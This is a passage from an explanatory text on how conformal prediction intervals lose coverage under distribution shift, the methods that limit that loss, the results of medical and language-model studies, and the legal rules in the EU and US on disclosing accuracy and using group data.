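Distribution shift is any difference between the cases a system is used on and its calibration data. The simplest kind is a change in the mix of cases, which statisticians call covariate shift. In the earlier example, the intervals covered 82 percent of B's patients with diabetes and 98 percent of the rest. If the share with diabetes rises from 50 to 90 percent, B's coverage falls from 90 to 83.6 percent, even though nothing has changed for either kind of patient. Calibrating each group separately protects against a change in the shares of A and B, but not against a change in the mix of patients within B.

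Base rates can also change. In label shift, some outcomes become more common, but people with a given outcome have the same features as before. If the intervals contain 95 percent of short and medium stays but only 75 percent of long ones, coverage falls from 90 to 85 percent when the share of long stays rises from a quarter to a half. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) demonstrates this problem for prediction sets by resampling test images to change how common each diagnosis is.

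A change in the relation between features and outcomes is harder to notice. If the local rehabilitation clinic closes, patients with records like those of earlier patients may wait six more days for a place elsewhere. The model receives the same features, so it still returns an interval of 6 to 14 days for someone who would have left on day 9 but now leaves on day 15.

Sometimes the calibration data were never representative. The admissions office in Romano and colleagues' example knows the later grades of only the students it admitted. If it chose them partly on unrecorded interviews, a rejected applicant might have done worse than an admitted student with the same test scores. Intervals calibrated on admitted students could then be wrong for other applicants, and the office cannot check because rejected applicants never get grades there. Similarly, lenders see repayment only from people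 they lent to, and doctors see a treatment's effects only in patients who received it.

Recommendations can also alter the outcomes they predict. A manager who sees a long forecast might call the rehabilitation clinic early, and the patient might then leave before the interval begins. Staff might instead treat the upper end of the interval as a deadline and discharge patients on that day. Coverage would then rise even though the forecasts had not improved, and the next recalibration would use lengths of stay that the displayed intervals had influenced.

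An updated model can break exchangeability even if the patients stay the same. The thresholds of 4 days for group A and 9 for group B were calculated from the old model's errors. If the new model is better for A and worse for B, keeping the old thresholds gives A unnecessarily wide intervals and B too little coverage.

Finally, some events are absent from the record. A hospital that calibrated its intervals in 2019 had no COVID-19 patients in its data.

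None of these changes necessarily widens the interval. Methods that vary the width from case to case can adjust it only if the features change. Even then, the model may not have been trained on data showing how large the errors are for such patients, and the interval could become narrower.

### How much coverage can be lost

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022) prove a limit on the loss in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*. It makes no assumptions about how the data are distributed:

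P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≥ 1 − α − Σ w̃_i · d_TV(R(Z), R(Z^i)), summed over the n calibration cases.

The terms have these meanings:

- Z is the list of calibration cases followed by the new case, and Z^i is the same list with calibration case i and the new case swapped.
- R turns such a list into a list of the model's errors.
- d_TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they do not overlap.
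- w̃_i is the weight of case i after scaling: w̃_i = w_i/(w_1 + … + w_n + 1). The analyst chooses each w_i between 0 and 1 in advance. In ordinary conformal prediction they are all 1.

If the cases are exchangeable, swapping any two of them doesn't change their joint distribution, so every distance is zero and the usual coverage guarantee holds. The bound depends on the distribution of the errors rather than of the full records, so a change in features that doesn't affect the errors doesn't lower the guaranteed coverage.

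For independent cases, each distance is at most 2d − d², where d is the distance between the distributions of an old case and the new one. In the infection example, d is at most 0.05 for the whole population. The bound on the loss of coverage is 9.7 points, and the actual loss is 4.5. For group B alone, d can be as high as 0.31, and the bound is 50 points, compared with an actual loss of 28.

If all the old cases come from one distribution, a simpler argument gives a tighter bound. Coverage cannot fall by more than d, which is 5 points overall and 31 in B. The general bound is useful when the old cases also differ from one another, for example when a hospital changes gradually. The hospital does not know d for either bound, because it has not yet seen the new outcomes.

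Giving recent cases more weight can reduce the loss of coverage. If each case has 0.99 times the weight of the one after it, and the distribution moves by at most 0.0001 per case, the bound limits the loss to 2 × 0.0001/(1 − 0.99), or 2 percentage points. With the same weights, the limit after a sudden change k cases ago is 0.99^k, which is 37 points after 100 new cases and 5 points after 300. A faster decay would adapt sooner but rely on fewer cases. With a factor of 0.9, the total weight is too small to give a finite 90 percent interval, however many cases there are.

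Barber and colleagues tested this on intervals for electricity transfers between two Australian states. Ordinary conformal prediction had 85.2 percent coverage, and the weighted version had 89.0 percent with intervals about 7 percent wider. When they shuffled the data, the ordinary method's coverage rose to 89.9 percent, so changes over time had caused the loss. In another test, they used 1,119 counties in the Eastern time zone to predict how the Democratic vote had changed in 1,957 other US counties. Ordinary 90 percent intervals contained 74.3 percent of the outcomes.

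### Weighting by a likelihood ratio

If only the mix of cases has changed, the hospital can make old patients count according to how common their kind has become. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019) introduced this method in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*. Each old case gets the weight

w(x) = (how common features x are among new cases)/(how common they were among calibration cases).

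The method weights the new case in the same way and treats its unknown error as infinite. It scales the weights to total 100 percent, then adds them from the smallest error to the largest, stopping at the first error where the total reaches 90 percent.

Suppose 9 of B's 19 calibration patients have diabetes, and they come from a population in which half do. Among new patients the share is now 80 percent, so patients with diabetes get a weight of 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 and the others get 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. If the new patient has diabetes, the weights, including the new patient's own, add up to 20. Each patient with diabetes then counts for 8 percent and each of the others for 2 percent. If the largest old error belongs to a patient with diabetes, the errors below it add up to only 84 percent, so the hospital must use the largest error instead of the second largest.

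The method fails when the old data contain too few cases of the kind that has become common. If the 19 patients came from a population where a tenth had diabetes, and only 2 of them had it, the new patient's own weight would be 29 percent of the total and the interval would be infinite.

Tibshirani and colleagues tested numerical prediction intervals for the noise of aircraft wings and deliberately changed the mix of test cases. Over 5,000 random splits, this change lowered average coverage from 90.2 to 82.2 percent, and weighting raised it to 90.8 percent. The researchers gave the method the correct weights, which a hospital would have to estimate. Weighting also made coverage vary more between splits, because a few cases with large weights contribute most of the information.

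Uneven weights also weaken coverage guarantees for a particular calibration sample. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) gives an example in which one rare kind of case has a weight of 21 and all others have weights of about 0.99. Bounds that scale with the largest weight are as loose in this example as they would be with one twenty-first of the data.

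A hospital can estimate the weights by training a classifier to distinguish old records from new ones and converting its probabilities into ratios. The method's main advantage is that it requires no outcomes for the new records, though it does require many of those records. It also requires that every kind of new patient had some chance of appearing in the old data, and that the relation between features and outcomes has not changed. The hospital needs new outcomes to check whether that relation has changed.

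Angelopoulos and colleagues explain that when base rates change, the weights should be based on outcomes instead of features. When outcomes are missing for applicants who weren't admitted, an admissions office could give each admitted student a weight of one divided by their probability of admission. This works only if admission depended on recorded features alone and every kind of applicant had some chance of getting in. It can fail if admission also depended on an unrecorded interview, or if a strict minimum test score ruled some applicants out.

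Text is difficult because there are too many possible inputs to estimate how common each has become. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, convert each question into 384 numbers that represent its meaning. They estimate weights from those numbers and cap the new question's weight so that the prediction set does not automatically include every answer. Because of the cap, coverage can still fall below the target if similar questions produce different errors in the old and new subjects.

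### Adjusting the level as outcomes arrive

Gibbs and Candès (2021) take a different approach in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*. Their method changes the miss rate used in the calculation after each outcome:

α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − err_t),

where err_t is 1 if the interval missed and 0 if it did not, and γ controls the speed of adjustment. With a target of α = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, a miss lowers α_t by 0.0045, which tends to widen the next interval. A hit raises it by 0.0005. Nine hits cancel one miss.

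However the data change, the share of misses after T outcomes differs from α by at most

(max{α_1, 1 − α_1} + γ)/(Tγ).

Starting at α_1 = 0.1, this is 181/T, so the hospital would need 18,100 outcomes before the formula guaranteed coverage within 1 percentage point of the target. The guarantee also applies only to average coverage over time, so some intervals can be far too narrow if others are wide enough to compensate.

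Gibbs and Candès tested the method on intervals for the daily volatility of share prices. During the 2008 financial crisis, intervals with a fixed α covered far too few of the outcomes for the US mortgage company Fannie Mae, while the adaptive intervals stayed close to the target coverage. Gibbs and Candès also derived a bound for shorter periods, but it assumed a known amount of change, a particular statistical model of the data, and a fixed forecasting model. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) describes a later version with a similar bound that needs none of these assumptions.

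Share prices are a favorable case for the method because an outcome arrives every trading day. A hospital learns the length of a stay only after the patient leaves, and an admissions office waits two years for grades. If outcomes exist only for admitted students, the method can adjust only for intervals that missed those students' grades.

A single adjustment for everybody can also restore overall coverage without helping B much. In the infection example, overall coverage returns to 90 percent if the intervals cover 94.7 percent of uninfected patients. A would then have 94.7 percent coverage and B about 65 percent. If the hospital adjusted B separately, no finite interval would cover the infected patients, who are 31 percent of B, so the method could reach 90 percent only by giving infinite intervals to at least two-thirds of B's patients.

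### Widening for a stated range of shifts

Cauchois and colleagues, whose work Gibbs and Candès summarize, make intervals that keep their coverage as long as the new distribution is within a chosen distance of the old one. The analyst sets that distance, and the method lowers the target miss rate enough to maintain coverage for every distribution within it.

This is easy to calculate if the analyst measures the distance, d, by total variation. Coverage can then fall by at most d, so a hospital that wants 90 percent coverage after a shift of up to 0.05 can aim for 95 percent. In the infection example, overall coverage would then be 0.95 × 95 percent, or just over 90 percent.

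B's coverage would still be only about 65 percent, because its shift is 0.31 rather than 0.05. Protecting B against that shift would mean aiming for 121 percent coverage, so its intervals would have to be infinite. The hospital must therefore choose the size of the shift separately for each group, and it cannot determine that size from calibration data collected before the shift.

### Monitoring with sequential tests

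A hospital can also watch for outcomes that fall outside their prediction intervals and recalibrate when there are too many. Repeating an ordinary statistical test every day would eventually produce a false alarm. Sequential tests avoid this by treating the test as a bet that something has changed.

Suppose the hospital starts with an imaginary stake of €1 and bets that B's miss rate has risen from 10 to 38 percent. It multiplies the stake by 3.81 after each miss and by 0.69 after each hit. If the miss rate is still 10 percent, the stake neither grows nor shrinks on average, so the bet is fair. The chance that such a bet ever turns €1 into €20 is at most 5 percent. The hospital can therefore check after every patient and sound an alarm if the stake reaches €20.

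If the infection has raised B's miss rate to 38 percent, the stake reaches €20 after roughly 11 patients in B, or about 70 patients overall. A similar bet on all patients' outcomes would take about 300 patients, because the overall miss rate rises only from 10 to 14.5 percent. Monitoring each group separately therefore detects a problem much faster when it affects only one group. These figures assume that the old miss rate was exactly 10 percent, which 19 calibration cases cannot establish, and that the hospital bets on the correct new rate. Barber and colleagues mention related tests that use the ranks of new cases to test exchangeability directly.

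Checking the features instead of the outcomes gives an earlier but less informative warning. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) compares eight classification tasks from supply chains before and during the COVID-19 pandemic. Standard detectors found a shift in all eight, but coverage fell by less than 1 percent in some tasks and more than 70 percent in others. The detectors' readings had almost no correlation with the size of the drop. A manager who stopped using the system at every alarm would have given up some forecasts that still worked.

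### Why an unprecedented event remains uncovered

On the day before the first infected patient arrives, the hospital's records are the same whether or not an infection is coming, so any method must return the same interval in both cases. Only an infinite interval is sure to contain the infected patient's stay, however long it is, and an infinite interval is useless for everybody else.

Each repair lacks something it needs on that day. Weighting needs old patients who resemble the infected ones. The adaptive method and the sequential test need misses to react to, so they can help only later patients. Widening needs a limit on the size of the shift, which nobody can estimate from data that include no infected patients. The Pareto extrapolation that Pasche and colleagues use can estimate errors larger than any in the old data, but only if the new errors follow the same tail. Barber and colleagues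 conclude that no method can guarantee coverage for a case from an entirely new distribution without further assumptions.

Those assumptions have to come from outside the data. For example, an epidemiologist might say that no plausible infection would keep patients in the hospital for more than 60 days. The hospital could plan for stays of up to 60 days, but that limit would be only as reliable as the epidemiologist's judgment.

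### Losses measured in new hospitals

Recent studies of medical systems have mostly used prediction sets. They applied models to recorded data from new places and did not follow systems in daily use.

The largest loss of coverage comes from a deliberate stress test. In *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction*, Eniolade (2026) trained five models to recognize chronic kidney disease, using data on 400 patients from a hospital in Vellore, India. The target coverage for the prediction sets was 90 percent. Actual coverage was 80 to 98 percent on held-out patients from the same data, but only 21 to 25 percent on 97 patients from Boston.

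This could not be seen from the size of the sets, which contained between 0.5 and 1.0 labels on average, as few as before or fewer. One of the models gave every Boston patient a single label and had 23.7 percent coverage. This is exactly the share of these patients who had the disease, so labeling everyone as sick would give the same coverage.

The test was unusually harsh. About 62 percent of the Indian patients had the disease, and seven of the 24 features were missing from the Boston data, so Eniolade filled them in with typical values from India. The study shows how badly coverage can fail without larger sets, but not how much it usually falls when a model is used at another hospital.

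Coverage fell less in two studies of gene activity. *A Generalizable and Interpretable Framework for Molecular Subtype Classification* tested prediction sets for types of pancreatic cancer on a new group of patients. Four conformal methods, including one that weighted the calibration data to correct for the shift, had coverage of 78 to 85 percent against a target of 95 percent. The sets still contained only 0.88 to 0.99 labels on average. *Evaluating Conformal Reliability of Pathway-Level Transcriptomic Signatures Under Cross-Cohort Shift* (2026) found that coverage for predictions of death from sepsis varied widely across four groups of patients that the model had not seen. Recalibrating with outcomes from the new patients brought coverage close to the target.

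Local recalibration also worked for images of white blood cells. *High performance white blood cell classification using ensemble CNNs* used 1,000 images from an outside collection for calibration and another 1,000 for testing. Coverage was 90.2 percent, close to the 90 percent target. Recalibration requires local cases with known outcomes, which might take years to accumulate for a small group.

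### Coverage by group at new sites

*Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift* (You, Ou and colleagues, 2026) examined groups directly. The researchers predicted deaths in hospital using data from the first day of intensive care. One dataset had 106,488 records from 82 hospitals, and the other had 58,879 patients from six units in one hospital. The researchers calibrated the prediction sets at some hospitals or units and tested them at others.

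The two groups were patients with and without a particular measurement on record, such as a laboratory result. Hospitals record different measurements depending on their routines, so each group's share of patients varies from hospital to hospital. Each figure below is the gap between a group's coverage and 90 percent, in percentage points, taking the larger of the two groups' gaps and averaging over repeated divisions of the sites.

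| Data | Model | Pooled calibration | Calibration by these groups | Calibration by three levels of predicted risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 82 hospitals | Logistic regression | 4.0 | 2.1 | 1.4 |
| 82 hospitals | Boosted trees | 2.9 | 2.6 | 0.9 |
| 82 hospitals | Neural network | 2.9 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| Six units | Logistic regression | 8.3 | 5.2 | 3.8 |
| Six units | Boosted trees | 6.0 | 4.1 | 2.6 |
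| Six units | Neural network | 5.8 | 2.9 | 3.8 |

Calibrating by group reduced the gap in every row but never removed it. You et al. explain that calibrating each group separately corrects for differences between groups, but cannot correct for a change in a group's errors at a new site. Calibrating by predicted risk usually did better, even though the researchers calculated the gap in the groups defined by measurements.

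The table also combines the patients from all the test sites, so too little coverage at one hospital can cancel out too much at another. A company that sells one system to many hospitals could therefore truthfully report 90 percent coverage for B even if no single hospital had it. When You and colleagues looked at each of the 82 hospitals separately, the benefit of calibrating by group shrank for all three models, and for boosted trees it became a disadvantage.

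Kodji, Attaoua and colleagues (2026) tested a genetic model across ancestries in *Improving the reliability of polygenic risk score-based prediction*. They trained it on 4,098 people of European ancestry with type 2 diabetes and used it to predict strokes, heart attacks and poor kidney function in a British study. The test groups were 17,574 White British, 1,145 South Asian and 749 African or Caribbean participants. They calibrated separately for each outcome, but not for each ancestry, and report that the prediction sets kept to the chosen error rate in most settings.

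But most people got no usable prediction. At an error rate of about 5 percent, the sets gave a single label to only 10 percent of White British participants for stroke and 21 percent for poor kidney function. In the other two groups, the shares for kidney function were 23 and 30 percent. The model identified people at risk about as well when the researchers took an equal number of people with the highest and lowest predicted risks.

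### Losses with language models

Someone who asks a language model for advice may get an answer from a different version or configuration than the calibrated one. In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) measured what happens when only the settings change. They varied how coarsely the computer rounds the model's internal numbers to save memory, and the "temperature", which controls how evenly the model spreads probability over possible answers. This gave 12 configurations for each of eight small models.

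On difficult multiple-choice questions, prediction sets had 90.2 percent coverage when the researchers calibrated and tested with the same configuration. When the configurations differed, coverage was 63.9 percent on average and 50.8 percent in the worst case, even though the questions and trained models were the same. The effect varied widely, and some mismatches raised coverage above the target.

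A cautious provider could calibrate every configuration separately and always use the largest threshold. Doula and Mühlhäuser prove that this keeps coverage at or above the target for every calibrated configuration. However, this approach makes many sets larger than necessary, and the guarantee does not apply to configurations that the provider adds later.

Coverage can also fall when new questions are on a different subject from the calibration questions. Lin and colleagues calibrated 16 open models on one of 17 subjects and tested them on another, for all 272 ordered pairs. Each question had six possible answers. For every model, some pairs had coverage well below the 90 percent target, and for several models more than half of the pairs fell short. The weighting method described above raised the median coverage of every model, but it also made the prediction sets somewhat larger.

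Advice often consists of several claims rather than one label. Some systems use conformal prediction to delete doubtful claims until the remaining answer is fully correct at a target rate. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) tests such filters with calibration claims written by a different model. Accuracy could fall below the target, especially on mathematics problems. It also fell sharply when the researchers replaced some true claims with plausible false ones. Adding enough false claims to the calibration data restored accuracy, but the filter then deleted the entire answer much more often.

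These experiments used benchmark questions and did not involve people seeking advice. They are good evidence that a coverage figure is specific to a model, configuration and kind of question, but the losses may differ in size for larger models.

### What to disclose beside the interval

The simplest disclosure states where the coverage figure comes from. For B it might read "calibrated on 19 group B patients who left this hospital between January and June 2026, with model version 3". The local recalibrations for sepsis and blood cells are a reason to name the place, and the tests with language models are a reason to name the version and settings. But the manager cannot tell from a date whether anything has changed since then. The hospital could add recent results, such as "the intervals contained 31 of the last 50 stays in B", which would show the effect of the infection.

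A warning for unfamiliar cases has to be calculated separately from the interval. *Trust Beyond Accuracy*, a study of numerical intervals for the properties of plastics, points out that a chemically new material and a familiar one can get intervals of similar width. A hospital could measure how far a patient's record is from the calibration records and add "few similar patients in our data" when the distance is large. The supply-chain results suggest that the manager could not tell from such a warning how unreliable the interval is. The warning would also fail to appear when the rehabilitation clinic closed, because the patients' records would look ordinary.

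Stress scenarios show what would happen if a stated assumption failed. For B, the hospital could show the manager how coverage depends on the share of patients in a new regime that the intervals always miss:

| Share of B's patients in the new regime | Coverage in B |
|---|---|
| None | 90% |
| 10% | 81% |
| 31% | 62% |
| 50% | 45% |

The calculation doesn't require a probability for the new regime, but someone has to decide which scenarios are worth showing. The hospital should also estimate how many extra days the missed patients would stay. Eniolade's test, a scenario run on real data, revealed a failure that good results on the original data had hidden. It did not test whether scenario results lead doctors to better decisions.

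The system can also abstain, giving no recommendation and leaving the case to a person. *Leveraging transformer-based artificial intelligence for enhanced anesthetic decision-making in orthopedic surgery* describes a system that may abstain when its numerical interval is too wide for clinical use. The blood-cell system sends a case to a specialist if its prediction set is empty or has several labels. *From static snapshots to longitudinal trajectories*, a review of AI in reproductive health, recommends abstention or human review both for wide intervals and for unfamiliar inputs.

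Under distribution shift, width alone is a poor way to decide when to abstain. In the pancreatic-cancer study, the method with the highest coverage gave every patient exactly one label, so it never abstained, but that label was wrong for 15 percent of patients instead of the intended 5 percent. Abstaining when recent predictions have missed too often would be more likely to catch such a failure, but only after some patients had already received bad forecasts.

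A width limit can also treat groups very differently. If the hospital's system abstained whenever an interval was wider than 14 days, it would give forecasts for everyone in A and for nobody in B. The manager would have to plan for B without the model even if the infection never came.

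## Legal duties to disclose accuracy and legal limits on using group data

A company that sells the bed forecast to hospitals may have a legal duty to tell them how accurate it is, including for particular groups. Other laws may limit how the company and the hospital use a patient's group membership. No court or regulator appears to have ruled on how any of the laws below apply to prediction intervals, so that is a matter of interpretation.

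### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act places its main duties on "high-risk" systems. Some are high-risk because they are used for tasks such as university admissions, hiring, credit scoring and emergency triage. Others are part of products that already need an outside safety assessment, including many medical devices. The Act calls the company that supplies a system the "provider" and the organization that uses it the "deployer".

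These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amendment signed on July 8, postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the listed uses and to August 2, 2028 for regulated products. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. A forecast that only helps a manager plan beds might not be high-risk.

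The European Commission's *Article 13* page gives the amended text on what providers must tell deployers, and its *Article 14* page gives the text on human oversight. The testing rule is in *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke.

| Article | Duty | What it could mean for the bed forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 9(8) | Test the system against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" chosen in advance | Require 90 percent coverage in A and in B before sale |
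| 13(3) | State the level of accuracy, the metrics used and known circumstances that could affect them | Give the average error, and warn that a new infection could increase it |
| 13(3) | State performance for specific groups "when appropriate" | Give the coverage in A and in B |
| 13(3) | Give information for interpreting the output "where applicable" | Explain that 90 percent is an average over patients |
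| 14(4) | Enable the people overseeing the system to understand its limits, avoid relying on it too much, interpret its output and override it | Let the manager reject a forecast |

None of these provisions requires providers to state the uncertainty of an individual case. A provider could report an average error of three days in the instructions and show the manager only a single number, such as "10 days," for each patient. Article 14 provides the best argument for requiring more, because a manager who sees only that number has little basis for deciding when to distrust the forecast. But the article applies "as appropriate and proportionate" and does not prescribe a display, so an interval is one way to comply but is not required.

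The duty to report performance for groups is also flexible, because the article does not define "when appropriate". Suppose the provider uses the pooled threshold of 5 days, and its tests show 95 percent coverage in group A and 74 percent in group B. Instructions that give only the overall figure would be hard to defend, because Article 13 also requires the instructions to be complete and correct.

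The instructions go to the hospital, and the manager may never read them. *Article 26*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires deployers to follow those instructions when using the system. Deployers must also support their staff's understanding of AI, but the European Union added in July that they need not guarantee any specific level of understanding. Hospital staff in the nurse-scheduling experiment misread uncertainty bands even with an explanatory note beside them, so correct instructions may not be enough to prevent such misreadings.

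Some of these rules could still change. The Act requires the Commission to encourage methods for measuring accuracy, and technical standards could include coverage as one of the measures. The Commission must also decide by August 2, 2027 where to limit the duties for products whose own safety laws protect people at least as well. Medical devices are among the products it can consider.

### US guidance on medical devices

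In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates AI systems that count as medical devices. The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) recommends what manufacturers should submit for review, including details of labeling, validation and monitoring. The document is a draft, and even the final version would not be binding, so it cannot require anyone to show a prediction interval.

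The guidance was still unfinished in the autumn of 2026. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that the FDA made finishing it a top priority for the fiscal year that began in October. In August, the FDA (2026) had asked for comments on how to regulate medical devices that use generative AI, and it plans to draft separate advice on them.

The draft suggests collecting evidence on whether a device benefits all relevant demographic groups similarly. Achieving 90 percent coverage in every group would not by itself provide this evidence, because similar benefit is closer to the outcome that Cresswell and colleagues measured than to equal coverage.

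The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act makes it illegal to sell a "misbranded" device, which includes one with false or misleading labeling. A manufacturer might break this rule by claiming 90 percent coverage for everyone on the label while knowing that coverage in B is 74 percent. The rule probably wouldn't cover the bed forecast, because the Act's definition of a device excludes software for the administrative support of a health care facility.

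### Auditing coverage and setting a person's interval

A hospital can use group data in three ways:

- It can audit coverage by checking how often past intervals contained the actual stays in A and in B. This requires the group of each patient in the audit but doesn't change anybody's forecast.
- It can use the audit to choose one rule for everyone. For example, it could add and subtract 9 days for all patients because B needs that much.
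- It can calibrate each group separately, as Romano and colleagues propose. It then needs every new patient's group, and two patients whose records differ only in their group can get different intervals.

Audits are the easiest to defend legally, and separate calibration is the hardest because it uses a person's group to calculate that person's interval.

### Sensitive data in the EU

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts the use of "special categories" of data, which include ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation. Sex and age are not included, so a hospital can calibrate prediction intervals by sex without an exemption for sensitive data, though ordinary data-protection rules still apply. The hospital needs a specific legal basis to calibrate them by ethnic origin.

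Article 4a of the AI Act, which the July amendment added, permits the use of sensitive data when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The exception it replaced, Article 10(5), covered only providers of high-risk systems. Article 4a also covers deployers and other AI systems because, as the European Union explains, these can cause bias too. It already applies, although the duties for high-risk systems do not. *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems* (van Bekkum, 2024) analyzes Article 10(5) alongside the duty to examine datasets for bias.

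An audit fits the article's conditions fairly well. Separate calibration has three difficulties:

- *Other data must not be good enough.* In the medical-expenditure study, pooled calibration with quantile functions came within about a point of equal coverage. If that also worked for the bed forecast, the hospital could hardly call the use of ethnic origin strictly necessary.
- *The user must delete the data once the bias is corrected.* Separate calibration needs the group of every new patient for as long as the system runs. The hospital could argue that each interval is a new correction and that it deletes the patient's group afterwards, but nobody has tested this argument.
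- *Other parties must not have access to the data.* A hospital that relies on Article 4a could not send its patients' ethnic origins to the software company, so it would have to calculate the thresholds itself.

Article 4a also deals only with data protection. The EU's Racial Equality Directive separately bans less favorable treatment on grounds of ethnic origin, including in health care and education. In the 2011 *Test-Achats* case, the EU's Court of Justice struck down an exemption that let insurers charge men and women different premiums on the basis of actuarial data. The case concerned prices rather than intervals, but it shows that a real group difference can still be an unlawful basis for treating individuals differently. *The AI Act's debiasing exception to the GDPR*, an article from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, points out that having group data doesn't guarantee a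 fair system.

### Employment tests in the United States

US law limits the use of group data most strictly in hiring. Before 1991, many state employment offices ranked applicants' scores on a standard aptitude test only against those of others in the same racial group. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 banned this practice. It prohibits employers from adjusting scores, using different cutoff scores or otherwise altering the results of employment-related tests on the basis of race, color, religion, sex or national origin.

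Separate calibration also makes comparisons within each group, but it compares the model's errors rather than the applicants' scores. Suppose a test predicts job performance on a scale of 0 to 100, with margins of 8 points for group A and 15 for group B. A cautious employer interviews everyone whose entire interval is at or above 60.

| Group | Margin | Lowest forecast that leads to an interview |
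|---|---|---|
| A | 8 points | 68 |
| B | 15 points | 75 |

The employer applied one rule to all the intervals, but in effect it set a cutoff of 68 for group A and 75 for group B. If the groups are racial, this looks very much like what the statute forbids. An employer who only displays the intervals has a better argument, because the forecasts are unchanged, but a range calculated by race is arguably part of the test result too. Until a court decides, using such intervals in hiring would be a serious legal risk.

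An audit does not change any applicant's result, so it does not raise this problem, but acting on the audit can raise others. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled against a city that threw out the results of a promotion exam because of their racial pattern. An employer is therefore safer if it sets its intervals before anyone takes the test.

### Credit, admissions and health care in the United States

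In any aspect of a credit transaction, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act bans discrimination based on race, color, religion, national origin, sex, marital status or age, among other grounds. Regulation B, which implements the act, bars lenders from considering race or sex when they evaluate an applicant. A lender that used race to set the width of the prediction interval around a repayment forecast would probably break this rule, even if the forecast itself ignored race.

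Age is a partial exception, because a statistically sound scoring system may use it as long as being 62 or older does not count against an applicant. Under that condition, the official commentary allows separate scorecards for different age groups, which is the closest these rules come to group-by-group calibration. Wider intervals for older applicants could still violate the condition if the lender bases its decision on the worse end of the interval.

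Regulation B also distinguishes between using race data to audit lending and using it to make lending decisions. Lenders generally may not ask applicants about their race, but for many mortgages they must collect this information so that regulators can monitor lenders. They may also ask about race to test their own compliance, if they tell applicants that answering is optional and that the law forbids discrimination based on the answer.

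Federal policy has moved away from policing neutral rules that harm one group more than another. An executive order of April 2025 told agencies to give such "disparate impact" cases low priority. In November 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed removing disparate-impact liability from Regulation B and adding limits on special lending programs that take race or sex into account. Lenders should check the regulation's current wording on both points. Removing disparate-impact liability would give lenders less legal reason to audit pooled intervals, but it would not permit them to calculate an applicant's interval by race, because the Equal Credit Opportunity Act itself bans treating applicants differently by race.

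Romano and colleagues' main example, college admissions, has become harder to put into practice since they published it. The Supreme Court held in *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023) that the race-conscious admissions programs of two universities were unlawful. An admissions office that saw a wider range of predicted grades for an applicant because of the applicant's race would invite a similar challenge, although the case did not concern forecasts.

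The law leaves more room to use group data in health care. A federal rule requires health care organizations that receive federal funds to make reasonable efforts to identify decision tools that use race, sex, age or similar traits, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from using them. These duties took effect in May 2025. The rule does not ban such tools outright, so a hospital could try to justify separate intervals for each group with evidence that pooled intervals fail a particular group.

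### Whether protected attributes should be used

Romano and colleagues argue that treating groups equitably may require knowing who belongs to them. Leaving a protected attribute out of a model does not prevent discrimination, and the attribute may carry information missing from the rest of the data. They cite research showing that women are less likely to commit a future violent crime than men with similar criminal records. A risk score that ignores sex can therefore overestimate the risk for women and lead to harsher decisions. For this reason, some places, including Wisconsin, adopted sex-specific risk tools.

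In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's Supreme Court rejected a defendant's claim that the use of sex in a tool for predicting reoffending violated due process, partly because including sex made the tool more accurate. The court also required that judges be warned that the scores are based on group data and cannot identify a particular high-risk person. A hospital could attach a similar warning to a 90 percent prediction interval.

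Romano and colleagues make a similar case for medicine. They write that race often provides relevant information, but they expect that better biological measurements may make it unnecessary. Medical opinion has shifted since 2019. A common formula for kidney function used to give Black patients a higher estimate than others with the same test results, which could delay their access to a transplant. In 2021, two US kidney organizations recommended a formula without race.

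Both examples concern the forecast itself, whereas equal coverage changes only the range around it. In the sentencing example, ignoring sex can make an estimate wrong for women, and a wider interval around the same estimate would not correct it. Romano and colleagues also say that protected attributes make it possible to rigorously evaluate a model's performance in each group. That is a strong argument for audits, but it does not by itself justify giving individuals different intervals.

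The main objection is that people should not be treated according to the average of their group. The Supreme Court applied this principle in *Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978). The department made women pay more into its pension fund than men because women live longer on average. The statistics were correct, but the court found the practice illegal because many women would not live longer than the average man. Similarly, a patient in group B who is easy to forecast gets an interval of 1 to 19 days because others in that group were hard to forecast.

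A defender can reply that the pooled interval also harms this patient's group, because it covers only 74 percent of the group's outcomes instead of the stated 90 percent. This reply is persuasive when the interval only informs a decision and the patient loses nothing from a wider one, but much weaker when the decision maker acts on the worse end of the interval, as the cautious employer does. A compromise is to show everyone the same interval and publish each group's coverage in the instructions. That would disclose the problem without making anyone's forecast depend on their group, though B's patients would still get the less reliable intervals.

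### When group data are missing

Without records of who belongs to a group, no one can check whether its coverage is equal, let alone guarantee it. Romano and colleagues acknowledge that their method works only where these data exist, and they leave other cases to future research. A hospital without the data has several options.

It can ask a sample of patients to state their group voluntarily. If B's true coverage is 74 percent, estimating it to within about 5 percentage points would take roughly 300 patients from B. The result could be misleading if patients who decline to answer have unusually long or unpredictable stays.

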